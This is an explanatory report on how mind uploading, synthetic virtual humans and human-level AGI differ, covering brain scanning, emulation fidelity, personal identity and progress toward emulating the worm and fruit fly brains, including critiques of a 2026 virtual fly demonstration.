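# How mind uploading, synthetic virtual humans and human-level AGI differ, and which is likely to come first

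## Three goals that are often treated as one

Mind uploading, synthetic virtual humans and human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) are three proposed kinds of artificial mind. Mind uploading aims to copy one person's brain into a computer, including the person's memories and character. A synthetic virtual human is an artificial person that looks, behaves or thinks like a human being but is not modeled on any individual's brain. Human-level AGI is a machine that matches human ability across a wide range of cognitive tasks, however it works inside. Futurists, neuroscientists and AI researchers often discuss the three together, and some treat one as a version of another. This report uses the three categories to sort their writings, but they are not an established taxonomy.

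Suppose a laboratory scans the brain of Helen Marsh, a retired piano teacher, and runs a model of it on a computer. A games studio invents Tom, a barman with a face, a voice and a life story, and players who chat with him for weeks think he is a human employee. An accounting firm rents a system that can do any job in the office, from payroll to contract law, but has no face, name or recognisable temperament.

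These machines serve different purposes. The copy of Helen is meant to benefit her or her family. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, mentions back-up copies and "digital immortality" among the reasons for emulating particular brains. Tom is meant to keep people company, and the office system is meant to get work done.

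Suitable answers would differ if all three were asked what their mother cooked on Sundays. The copy has to give Helen's answer, and if Helen has forgotten, the copy should have forgotten too. If it invents a meal, it has failed. Tom never had a mother, so the studio wants him to invent a meal, provided he tells the same story next week. The office system can decline the question and still do its job. If they were then given a tax return, an accurate copy of Helen would do it badly, because she never learned bookkeeping. A perfect return would be a reason to doubt that the copy was really of her.

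### Neurons, connectomes and general ability

A brain is a network of neurons, cells that pass electrical and chemical signals to one another at junctions called synapses. The human brain has tens of billions of neurons and more than 100 trillion points of connection, according to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, a set of interviews with brain researchers at MIT. A connectome is a map of a nervous system's neurons and the connections between them.

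Biologists have long had the complete connectome, or wiring diagram, of *C. elegans*, a worm one millimetre long. Davy Deng, one of the doctoral students in the McGovern interviews, points out that scientists have still not emulated the worm's brain activity in a computer, and he concludes that the diagram alone does not hold enough information. Some of the missing information is chemical. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, explain that electron microscopy, the usual mapping method, captures very little about the transmitters, receptors and ion channels that determine how strong a synapse is and how readily a neuron fires.

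AGI differs from narrow AI, which handles one restricted kind of problem. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (Rathi, 2022) gives the example of AlphaGo, a narrow AI that mastered the board game Go but could not carry that skill over to a similar game. An AGI would learn chess and then apply what it had learned to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

Definitions of AGI mostly concern what a system can do. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reserves the term for a system that does at least as well as the median person across a very wide range of mental work. *Creating Intelligence* (2026) describes the usual conception as a black box that mirrors selected abilities of adult humans, chiefly language and academic skill. Neither definition requires the system to resemble a brain internally. A system designed or trained without copying the brain's mechanisms is de novo AGI, while one that borrows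 principles from neuroscience without reproducing any actual brain is neuromorphic AGI.

### Matching the output and matching the mechanism

A phone app could reproduce a grandfather clock that loses two minutes a day by either simulating or emulating it. A simulation matches the clock's output, and the programmer may produce that output in any way that works. An emulation models the pendulum, the escapement and every gear, and loses two minutes a day because its pendulum, like the real one, is slightly too long. The two apps behave differently when someone makes a change that the simulation's programmer did not foresee. For example, shortening the pendulum speeds up the real clock, and the same change speeds up the emulation, but the simulation still loses two minutes a day.

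Sandberg and Bostrom took the word from computer science, where an emulator is software that reproduces the low-level workings of another program or machine. In their usage a simulation mimics outward results and an emulation mimics the internal causal dynamics, at some suitable level of description. A footnote of theirs puts this formally. Let a system have an internal state *x* that changes by a rule *f* under inputs *I*, and let a rule *g* turn the state into an output *O*:

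x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

Another system, with state *X* and rules *F* and *G*, simulates the original if it produces the same outputs, within a tolerance, from the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the original if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The likeness must therefore come from how the state evolves. The simulated dial matches the original only through a clever choice of *G*, so it is not an emulation.

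Chaos is a problem for the strict version. Two chaotic systems that start in almost the same state soon diverge, and since even three neurons can behave chaotically, a brain very probably does. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, on which the model's errors need only be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. So "exact emulation" can mean that Helen's copy stays within the range of things Helen herself might have done, but not that the two say the same words at the same moment for the rest of their lives.

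Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the same distinction and apply it to a language model trained on one person's diary. The model convincingly reproduces the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, however, it will most likely make up a plausible one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. They argue that the model fails because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, and many different brains could have produced the same pages. Such a system is a behavioural replica, a model of a named person built from records rather than a brain scan.

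Zanichelli and colleagues set a minimum standard for what counts as an emulation, which they call a minimal brain emulation, and they stress that a model can meet it and still be inaccurate. A model's accuracy, or fidelity, is how closely its activity and behaviour match those of the original brain on stated tests. Nobody yet knows how much biological detail high fidelity would require.

Neuroscientists also use "simulation" more loosely. Koene (2006), a neuroscientist who works on emulation, applies the word to models that explore a limited set of biological effects. His example is his own program that grows nerve fibres according to general growth rules, which models a good deal of biological mechanism but not any particular person's brain. He reserves "emulation" for the attempt to equal the function of an original, individual brain, and "mind uploading" for moving a specific person's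 mind into such an emulation. All three terms concern modelling brains, so they don't cover invented people or de novo AGI.

In the short comparison of the three goals below, the success test for uploading comes from Sandberg and Bostrom, and the one for AGI comes from *From AGI to ASI*. The closest match in either work for virtual humans is Sandberg and Bostrom's "social role-fit", which an emulation achieves when people accept it in some social role, such as a normally human job. This test can also apply to an invented person if the requirement for a scanned brain is dropped.

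| Goal | What it reproduces | What data it needs | What counts as success | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind uploading | The internal mechanisms of one particular person's brain | A scan of that brain fine enough to show its synapses, and probably chemical and activity data as well | Activity more like the original brain's than any other's; most of the person's memories and skills survive | A fluent stranger with the right name, who invents memories |
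| Synthetic virtual human | Human appearance, behaviour or thought in general | Recordings of many people's speech, writing, faces and movements, or average brain data | People accept it as a person in the role its makers intended | A stilted manner, or a life story that changes from week to week |
| Human-level AGI | Human ability, by any mechanism | No fixed kind: whatever text, examples or experience produce the ability | At least median human performance on a very broad set of cognitive tasks | Skill that stops at the edge of what the system has practised |

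### Where writers run the goals together

Goertzel (2007), an AI researcher, gave a talk about Novamente, a system his team hoped would reach general intelligence. The software controlled a humanoid figure in a simulated 3D world, where it played fetch with a figure steered by a human teacher. The teacher also hid objects to test whether the AI remembered that they still existed. Goertzel described the plan as building an artificial baby that would learn everything it needed from its own experience, which makes it an AGI project. Then, "getting into an uploading vein", he added that one could also make such a figure "a virtual Martine or a virtual Ben".

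Goertzel says he is changing the subject, and elsewhere in the same talk he carefully separates emulating the brain from building AGI by computer science, so this is hardly a mistake. But he leaves out the hard part, which is how the system would get Ben's memories. A baby that learns from its own experience ends up with its own memories. Ben's would have to come from a scan of his brain or, for a replica that only reproduces his behaviour, from records of what he has said and written. A simulated room and a humanoid body provide neither the scan nor the records. Goertzel went on to imagine partial uploads, baby AIs and human-controlled avatars mixing in an online world like Second Life. The goals may be easy to confuse because each would appear on a screen as a figure that walks and talks.

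"Martine" is presumably Martine Rothblatt, the futurist and biotech executive who later argued for what she called mindclones. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026), a magazine feature, lists mindclones alongside head transplants. It describes their goal as conscious software avatars, names artificial intelligence as the key technology, and gives their status as "available in unconscious formats". An avatar that needs AI and no brain scan is a different product from an upload, however good it gets, but a reader could easily conclude from this entry that a weak form of uploading is already on the market. Catherine Liang, another of the McGovern interviewees, distinguishes the two. She expects that models may one day imitate a person closely enough to serve as a "digital descendant", and she treats whole brain emulation as a further possibility with its own conditions.

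Surveys of routes to AGI also blur the goals by treating brain emulation as a means to AGI rather than an end in itself. Rathi lists human brain emulation alongside AIXI (a mathematical ideal of a reward-seeking agent, which no computer can run exactly) and architectures that rebuild the mind's main processes one by one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls whole brain emulation "an alternative pathway to AGI". Emulation may well be a route to AGI, but treating it as one changes the standard of success, because it doesn't matter whose brain is scanned if the only goal is AGI.

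Rathi's own criteria for human-level AGI conflict with the goal of preserving a person. He wants "human-level" to exclude undesirable human features such as emotional bias and false memories, and he considers it a drawback of brain emulation that the emulated mind might change its goals. But someone who wants to preserve Helen needs the copy to keep her prejudices, her false memories and her freedom to change her mind, even though removing them would make it a better employee.

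Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, make a similar mistake in the opposite direction. They define an upload as indistinguishable from the original brain, with all its owner's traits. Yet within a page they call it inevitable that emulation will lead to superintelligence, partly because the upload will be "born" with perfect, infallible memory. An exact copy of Helen would have Helen's memory, including its lapses. Engineers might later speed the copy up or connect it to a database, and the paper's abstract does say that uploads would probably be modified. But someone would have to design those improvements, which do not follow from the upload being faithful.

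### What "first" means

Forecasts of when each goal will be reached are harder to compare than they look, because small changes in how a goal is defined can change when it counts as reached. Goertzel expected computer science to produce AGI well before neuroscience could, and named a year for each. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay whose author had spent a year researching brain emulation, finds it plausible that today's readers will live to see the first human brain running on a computer, probably within the next few decades but not the next few years.

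AGI has at least two meanings. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) separates functional AGI, which replicates what the human brain does across a wide range of tasks, from structural AGI, which replicates the brain's structure or finds an equivalent architecture and can then acquire its own knowledge up to the human level. Functional AGI could arrive without any help from neuroscience. Structural AGI, at least in the version that copies the brain, shares much of its work with emulation, so the gap between those two is probably smaller. *Creating Intelligence* argues that children have the same general intelligence as adults but less training data, so accumulated knowledge is a poor measure of general intelligence. On that view, a machine could pass every professional examination and still not be AGI.

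Emulation is similarly ambiguous. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a species-generic emulation, which shows the full range of human behaviour and learning, from an individual one, which resembles one particular brain more than any other. A generic emulation would be a historic achievement, but it would not be an upload of anybody. The forecast in *Building Brains on a Computer* is about a digital brain that behaves indistinguishably from biological ones, and either kind could fulfil it. Virtual humans will exist soon, or already do, if they need only a convincing face and manner. If Tom must also have experiences, it's unclear how anyone would know he did. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a theorist at the McGovern Institute, notes that scientists have no agreed way to measure consciousness.

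Whether AGI comes before mind uploading depends partly on how AGI is defined. If a working emulation of a capable adult counts as AGI, then AGI will arrive no later than the emulation, and "AGI will come first" means only that some other route will produce it sooner. If the emulation does not count, perhaps because the person emulated falls below the median on too many tasks, either order is possible. Whether it should count is disputed.

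## Mind uploading as the copying of one particular brain

An upload must have one particular person's memories, skills and character. A model that talked, learned and joked like a healthy adult would still be a failure if that adult had never existed. The same standard applies to animals, although they can't be questioned about their memories. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that people who know the animal should be able to recognise it in the emulation. A dog owner, for example, would have to recognise her own dog from traits such as its dislike of umbrellas.

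Much of the difference between one brain and another is in the fine wiring. Koene points out that the columns of neurons in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, share a common structure, but the details of their circuits differ from column to column and from person to person. Copying Helen Marsh's brain would therefore require getting those details from her own brain, since a textbook could supply only the general plan.

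Engineers might be able to copy those details without knowing what they do, much as someone can copy out a sonata without understanding harmony. Sandberg and Bostrom's working hypothesis is that an emulation needs an inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules for how each part responds to its neighbours, and that the behaviour of the whole will follow. They think engineers would still need some understanding to decide which parts belong in the inventory and to check that the result behaves properly.

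### From living tissue to a running model

The work would ideally start while Helen is alive. The process Zanichelli and colleagues describe begins with recordings of neurons firing in a living brain. Modellers use these recordings to set the model's parameters (the numbers that fix how each cell and synapse responds) and later to check its behaviour. But in humans, researchers can make such recordings only in clinical settings and only from very small parts of the brain. Helen's copy would therefore depend mainly on what researchers could learn from her brain tissue after her death.

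Technicians would then fix the brain, treating it with chemicals that hold its structure in place. Fixation ends all activity, so anything the brain held only as a pattern of firing would be lost, including whatever Helen was thinking about at the time. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the copy to have amnesia for the period just before the scan. They do not expect it to lose her personality, because people have recovered from comas, and from near-drownings in cold water that temporarily stopped their brain activity. These cases are less reassuring about lost chemistry, because a near-drowned brain still has its own receptors and ion channels when it warms up, whereas a copy has only those that the scan detected.

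Next, machines slice the brain and microscopes photograph the slices. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, so the experts at the 2007 workshop that led to the roadmap settled on slices 50 nanometres thick, with a resolution of 5 nanometres across each slice. At that resolution, a human brain comes to about 1.4 × 10²¹ voxels, or three-dimensional pixels. Sandberg and Bostrom calculate that a thousand electron microscopes, each with a thousand beams, could image the brain in just under four years if only a tenth of the tissue needed the full resolution.

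Some slices will be damaged. Software can fill small gaps by estimating what was there, but Sandberg and Bostrom say that engineers might have to fill a large lost volume with generic neurons and connections. That is a reasonable repair for a model of the human brain in general, but not for a copy of Helen's. If the lost tissue held her memories of her sister, the copy would lack them, however smoothly it ran. Electron microscopes also miss most of the chemistry, even in perfect slices. One alternative is expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until light microscopes can resolve its synapses and keeps the labels that mark particular molecules.

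Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice and marks its synapses, and people proofread the result. When Sandberg and Bostrom wrote, tracing by hand took one or two hours per cubic micrometre, which was far too slow even for a small piece of cortex. Automatic tracing is much faster, but proofreaders miss some of its mistakes.

The finished map shows which cells connect, but the modeller also needs to know how each cell behaves and how its behaviour changes with use. Koene told MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that the workshop's report was never really a roadmap, because it dealt almost entirely with scanning structure and did not explicitly address "system identification", which means working out what an unknown device does to its inputs when nobody can read its design. Sandberg and Bostrom do list how much function one can deduce from a scan among their main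 uncertainties, but Koene is right that they offer no worked-out method for solving the problem.

Zanichelli and colleagues call inferring a brain's function from its structure an unsolved challenge. They add that even recordings of the brain's activity are often not enough, because different sets of model parameters can fit the same recording. Modellers can narrow the choice by stimulating chosen neurons and watching how the others respond. Researchers can hope to do this systematically in a worm, but no one could do it for every cell in a human brain. In 2008 neuroscientists also knew of about ten major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, substances that adjust how neurons respond, and Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation probably has to model all their interactions.

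Running the model also introduces errors. A computer simulates a brain in small time steps, whose length the modeller chooses. Linssen and Koene (2025) explain in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that halving the step typically doubles the computation, while too long a step can make neurons fire in sync when the real ones would not. The model must also change as a brain does, because synapses come and go over hours and days, and nerve fibres grow and retract over months. A copy without these changes might closely resemble Helen in its first week but be unable to form lasting memories of that week.

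Finally, the copy needs a body, either a simulated one in a virtual world or a robot. People deprived of sensation or movement show mental deficits within a few days, so a brain model running with no input would probably not stay well for long. Sandberg and Bostrom do not expect the body to be a major bottleneck, but they point out that the spinal cord also learns, and a scan that stops at the neck loses what it has learned. That loss would matter to a piano teacher. The emulated brain might adapt to a generic spinal cord, but this could take months, like rehabilitation after an injury, and the copy would be more or less paralysed until then. Scanning Helen's own cord would avoid the problem and add little work, since the cord weighs about 2.5% as much as the brain and has only some 13.5 million neurons.

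### How much detail is enough

All of these steps depend on how detailed the model of the brain has to be. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels of detail, adapting a scheme that John Fiala presented at the workshop. Each level from 5 to 9 includes everything in the level above it in the table.

| Level | What the model keeps track of |
|---|---|
| 1 | Mental functions, as blocks of information processing |
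| 2 | Brain regions and the links between them |
| 3 | The average activity of populations of neurons |
| 4 | The firing of individual neurons and the changing state of their synapses |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of a cell |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites, the small molecules of cell chemistry |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and which genes are active |
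| 8 | The states of protein complexes |
| 9 | Where in the cell those complexes are |
| 10 | The positions of single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

The computing estimates rise steeply down the table. At level 4 a human brain has about 10¹⁵ connections, which need 8 bytes each, or 8,000 terabytes in all. Running the model in real time takes about 10¹⁸ operations per second. At level 5 the modeller divides the neurons into about 10¹⁵ compartments and updates each one 10,000 times a second, at roughly 1,000 operations per update:

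10¹⁵ × 10⁴ × 10³ = 10²² operations per second

A level 6 emulation tracks about a hundred substances in each of 10¹⁶ compartments, which brings the total to 10²⁵. The fastest supercomputer of 2008 reached about 10¹⁵, so real-time emulation would have taken a thousand such machines at level 4, ten million at level 5 and ten billion at level 6. The memory required grows much more slowly, from 8,000 terabytes at level 4 to 10,000 at level 5. Sandberg and Bostrom call the figures rough and "quite debatable". A shortage of processing power is one of the less serious problems, because an underpowered computer could still run the same Helen slowly.

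Choosing the wrong level would be worse, because the model would leave out something that makes Helen who she is. Whether any level short of single molecules is safe depends on whether the brain has what physicists call scale separation, meaning that below some level the details no longer affect what happens above. A laser has it, so a physicist can predict how the beam grows and fades from a few large-scale quantities without tracking the enormous number of atoms that interact with the light. Turbulent water doesn't, because small eddies keep changing the large ones. Brain emulation assumes that the brain is like the laser in this respect. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if it isn't.

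Nobody has yet shown where the break is, or that there is one. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants favoured levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. The poll is weak evidence because the group was small and had an interest in the subject. Participants also said that capturing an individual may take more detail than capturing a human being in general, which matters for uploading in particular. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum for capturing what is specific to one brain, and others thought it was level 5.

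Genetics gives some reason to think that fine chemistry matters. Linssen and Koene mention a common variant of the COMT gene that researchers have linked to better working memory. The gene affects how quickly the front of the brain breaks down dopamine. A level 4 model contains no proteins, so it could not represent this cause. It might still reproduce the effect on memory if someone knew which synapses to strengthen or weaken, and by how much.

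Modellers could find the answer by modelling the same tissue at several levels of detail and checking when a simpler model starts to behave differently. Zanichelli and colleagues want to do this first in worms, fish larvae and fruit flies, by collecting data on structure, activity and chemistry from the same individual animals. Success in a fly would be strong evidence that emulation can work, but the level of detail needed to reproduce how a fly walks may not be enough to reproduce a person's sense of humour.

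### Testing the likeness

Linssen and Koene, who work at the Carboncopies Foundation, a group devoted to brain emulation, assume that emulation will one day work and ask how to judge the results. They propose to measure an emulation's fidelity by giving it and the original person a large set of tests and comparing the two profiles of scores.

Some of the tests measure how often neurons fire, how the intervals between their signals vary, and which cells tend to fire together. Others are ordinary psychological tests, such as the N-back task, in which a person watches a series of letters and responds whenever the current letter matches the one shown a set number of places earlier. A third group covers the individual's own memories and professional skills. A good copy of Helen should recall her first pupil, play as well as she does and make about as many mistakes on the N-back task. If Helen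 had dyslexia, the copy should have it too.

Even an exact copy of Helen only has to score within her own range of variation, so somebody would have to test her several times before the scan to measure that range. Linssen and Koene would also test the copy as soon as it starts running, because being uploaded is a drastic experience that could change anyone's personality and goals.

Higher fidelity costs more at every stage, and the trade-off is clearest in tracing. When researchers reconstructed the brain of a fruit fly larva, manual proofreading suggested that they had missed some synapses. Such errors may be rare, but neuroscientists think the brain stores memories in synaptic connections, so Linssen and Koene argue that missing a synapse could erase or distort a memory. The copy would then seem to have retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories from before an injury. Nobody knows how much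 memory a given error rate would erase. If the brain spreads each memory over many synapses, losing a few at random might do little harm, but the same number of errors concentrated in one region could be serious. Longer computation makes the tracing more accurate, though with diminishing returns, and at some point someone has to decide that the remaining errors are not worth the money to fix. Linssen and Koene expect different companies to stop at different points, and they worry that only the rich will get the best emulations.

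They also admit that nobody has agreed on a standard set of tests or on passing scores, and that even a comprehensive set would be necessary but not sufficient. One gap is that examiners can only check memories that Helen has told them about or that someone else shares. If the scan destroys her brain, nobody can ever check the copy's memory of an afternoon she spent alone in Lisbon and never mentioned. For animals, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest partly closing this gap by training the animal before scanning it and seeing whether the emulation remembers the training. Helen could likewise learn a list of invented words a few months before the scan and tell no one outside the test team. If the copy knew the words, its memory of Lisbon would be more credible, though still unproven.

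### Whether the copy would be Helen

Suppose the copy passes every test, and Helen's sister and former pupils cannot tell it from her. This would settle the engineering question of whether the copy behaves as Helen would. Helen might still ask whether she would survive the procedure. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) divides that question into whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

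Chalmers considers three ways of uploading. Destructive uploading freezes the brain, analyses it layer by layer and loads the result into a computer. Gradual uploading replaces the neurons one at a time with tiny devices that learn what each neuron does and then take over its work. Nondestructive uploading reads the whole brain with very fine imaging without harming it, although he notes that no such technology is in sight.

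Chalmers argues that a person whose neurons were gradually replaced by devices would most likely remain conscious. If each device did exactly what its neuron did, the person would behave as before and keep saying that nothing had changed. Consciousness would then have to vanish suddenly, when a single tiny part was replaced, or fade slowly while the person sincerely reported that all was well. Chalmers finds both hard to believe. Philosophers who hold that consciousness is essentially biological will reject his conclusion. The argument also assumes perfect replacements, so it gives less reason to think that a copy with missed synapses and guessed parameters would be conscious.

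Even a conscious copy might not be the original person. In Chalmers's example of nondestructive uploading, a man called Dave has his brain uploaded and walks away, leaving a conscious copy, DigiDave, in the computer. Both would pass any test of memory or character, yet most people would say that the man who walked away is Dave. If DigiDave is not Dave in this case, it is hard to see how destroying the original brain could make him Dave, which suggests that destructive uploading would kill Dave and leave only a copy.

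One reply is that a person continues as whatever later being is most closely connected to them, so DigiDave is Dave only if the biological Dave is gone. This makes Dave's survival depend on what happens to another body, which many people find unacceptable. Chalmers thinks optimists do better to treat the case as fission, the splitting of one person into two. This view draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit. It holds that Dave survives as both men and that survival matters more than strict identity, but it leaves the dispute over the house unresolved.

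Gradual uploading, by contrast, suggests that a person could survive the process. If surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for a hundred months, no single month seems to end his life, so he apparently survives the whole process. The surgeons could do the same over a few hours or a few seconds, and it's unclear why replacing the whole brain at once should be any different. A pessimist can answer that a person survives because of the intermediate stages, much as a ship stays the same ship if its crew replaces the planks one by one, while a replica built elsewhere from new planks is a different ship.

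In a 2009 survey that Chalmers cites, philosophers considered a related case, a teletransporter that destroys a body and rebuilds it from new matter. Of the respondents, 38% leaned towards calling this survival and 31% towards calling it death. Those who think a person continues through psychological links such as memory favoured survival by 67% to 22%, while those who think a person is a biological organism favoured death by 70% to 12%. More accurate scanning would not change either group's view, because the example already assumes a perfect copy.

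Linssen and Koene pass over this dispute when they write that the data come from one individual's brain and that this implies the preservation of that individual's identity. The data in DigiDave also come from Dave's brain, but Dave is still alive. In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2019) thinks a future theory of consciousness could reveal a further fact about personal identity, as genetics did about fatherhood. Before anyone knew about DNA, a reasonable person might have thought that being a child's father meant only acting as the father and being accepted as one. Genetics then revealed a biological relationship that many people care about. Kent thinks a theory of consciousness might similarly show that an emulation is not the person it came from, even if the two function identically.

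Chalmers leans towards optimism but says he would hesitate before undergoing destructive uploading. He is reasonably confident that he would survive gradual uploading. But many people expect destructive uploading to be feasible first, because it works on dead tissue that technicians can slice and photograph without time pressure, while gradual uploading needs a device that can replace each neuron in a living brain.

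## How far brain emulation has got

Nobody has yet convincingly emulated any animal's brain, not even that of a worm with 300 neurons. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams of the worm and the fruit fly, a partly checked one of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, and computer models that reproduce some of what these circuits do. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 if everyone in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software is included.

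Zanichelli and colleagues use "whole-brain" for any model that includes at least 90% of a brain's neurons. A model can meet that standard even if it simulates the behaviour of most of those neurons incorrectly.

### The worm

The worm *C. elegans* ought to be easy to emulate. The first map of its nervous system appeared in 1986, after 15 years of work, and showed about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. Researchers combined slices from five animals (three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and an adult male), so the map did not describe any single worm. About ten individuals have since been mapped, and as many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two hermaphrodites of the same age. Nobody knows how much these differences affect behaviour.

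Signals in the worm also travel outside the mapped connections. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers switched on individual neurons with light while recording from others in the worm's head, to measure how signals pass between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the map did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they do not touch. Many of these chemicals are probably neuropeptides, which are small protein-like molecules. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, and no simulation of the worm yet includes any of them.

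OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, tried to simulate the worm from its ion channels up. Its members had electrical measurements for only a few of those channels and took the rest from other species. Their virtual worm could crawl, but its body sent no sensory feedback to its nervous system. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, added that feedback. It has 136 detailed neurons and a body with 96 muscles, and it zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real worm does.

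BAAIWorm's designers could check only five of its neurons against electrical recordings. They then adjusted synapse strengths until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms, so the resemblance partly results from this fitting. The wiring also matters, because the virtual worm moves forward badly when the designers delete its synapses or gap junctions. But the model leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons and reproduces only one behaviour.

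Another team ignored the wiring and trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The best networks predicted the worms' brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues report that extending the forecast from 20 time steps to 180, or roughly two minutes, would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. The result would still be a simulation, because nothing in the networks corresponds to the worm's circuits.

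### The fruit fly

In October 2024, the FlyWire Consortium completed its map of the brain of one adult female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synaptic connections. Proofreading took 33 person-years, or about 19 minutes per neuron. In 2018, when another team first traced neurons in images of a whole fly brain, each neuron took more than 11 hours.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the map into a model that runs. They gave 127,400 neurons the same simple behaviour, known as leaky integrate-and-fire:

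dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T,  dg/dt = −g / τ

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage, *V_rest* is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and *g* is the input it is still receiving. The constants *T* (20 milliseconds) and *τ* (5 milliseconds) determine how quickly the voltage and the input fade. Each spike from another neuron raises or lowers *g* by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two cells. When *v* reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and its voltage returns to *V_rest*. By these equations, a resting neuron fires only if spikes arrive through about 160 excitatory synapses at once.

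The number of synapses between each pair of neurons came from the map. Software had predicted each neuron's transmitter, which determined whether its synapses excited or inhibited other neurons. Most of the other constants came from earlier studies. Shiu and colleagues fitted only the figure of 0.275. They chose it so that strong stimulation of the sugar-sensing neurons would make MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

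They then tested the model on feeding and antenna grooming. In the largest test, they stimulated 106 types of neuron in the model and used light to activate the same types in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the proboscis extend, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did. Of the 164 predictions the team could check, 91% were right.

That figure slightly overstates the model's accuracy. Most of the 106 types have no effect on the proboscis, so someone who guessed "no effect" every time would have been right about 92 of them, against the model's 101. Without this test the score falls to 84%. The model also made a new prediction, which is a better reason to take it seriously. Biologists had thought that taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to food. In the model these neurons suppressed feeding, and when Shiu and colleagues activated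 them in real flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often to weak sugar solution. The team also shuffled the model's connection strengths at random. Sugar activated MN9 in every run with the real strengths, but in only 1 run out of 100 with shuffled ones.

A neuron called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis but has no such effect in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom works by silencing another inhibitory neuron, which cannot happen in a model where every neuron is silent until something stimulates it. The model also got a neuron called Usnea wrong, probably because it depends on neuropeptides. The model doesn't include hunger or learning. Because its synapses never change, it falls short even of level 4 in Sandberg and Bostrom's scheme.

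Uploading also requires a model to reproduce a particular individual. The living flies in these experiments were not the one whose brain had been sliced years earlier to make the map, so the results concern fruit flies in general. Even genetically identical flies have lasting individual habits, such as a preference for turning left or right, and none of the tests examined whether the model had kept the habits of the fly it came from.

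### The fly in a virtual body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup, released a video of a virtual fly. Shiu, one of Zanichelli's co-authors, is Eon's head of engineering. The fly walks across a sandpit towards slices of banana, stops to clean its antennae, walks on and eats, while a brain-shaped cloud of dots flickers beside it. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Eon's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". The 91% appears to be the score from Shiu's earlier tests. Those tests used a brain model without a body, and many concerned which neurons respond to a taste, so the figure does not measure how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

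Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published two days later, gave a much more cautious account. When virtual dust settles on the antennae, the software activates the matching touch neurons in the brain model and runs the model for 15 milliseconds. If the activity reaches certain descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, a ready-made controller moves the forelegs. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats. Most of the parts came from other groups' published work.

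| Part of the demonstration | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Which brain neurons connect, and through how many synapses | The connectome |
| Whether a synapse excites or inhibits | Software predictions from microscope images |
| How a neuron responds to its inputs | One simple equation for all neurons, with one fitted number |
| Vision | A separate model trained to detect motion, which barely affects behaviour so far |
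| How strongly dust or sugar stimulates the brain | Settings chosen by hand |
| How brain activity steers the body | A few descending neurons out of more than 1,000, with hand-set effects |
| Leg movements in walking | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| The body | NeuroMechFly, a published model with 87 joints, based on a scan of a different fly |

The connectome can therefore influence when the fly walks, turns, grooms or eats, but it doesn't generate the movements themselves. In a real fly, thousands of neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn the brain's commands into steps. Eon's model has no nerve cord. The neuroscientist Zeleznikow-Johnston (2026), in *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, argues that the video would look much the same if a three-line script replaced the brain: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise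 walk. Virtual flies can also move convincingly without a connectome. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes one that walks and flies under the control of an artificial neural network trained on recordings of real flies.

Bing Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, built what she calls a "digital sphinx" to show that a lifelike walk is not evidence of a lifelike brain. Her team connected a worm's connectome to a fly's virtual body and used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to teach a network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon Systems used reinforcement learning too, but Eon describes hand-set links and controllers trained by imitation. If Eon's own description is right, the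 sphinx had a more powerful translator than Eon's fly, so the two cases are not quite comparable.

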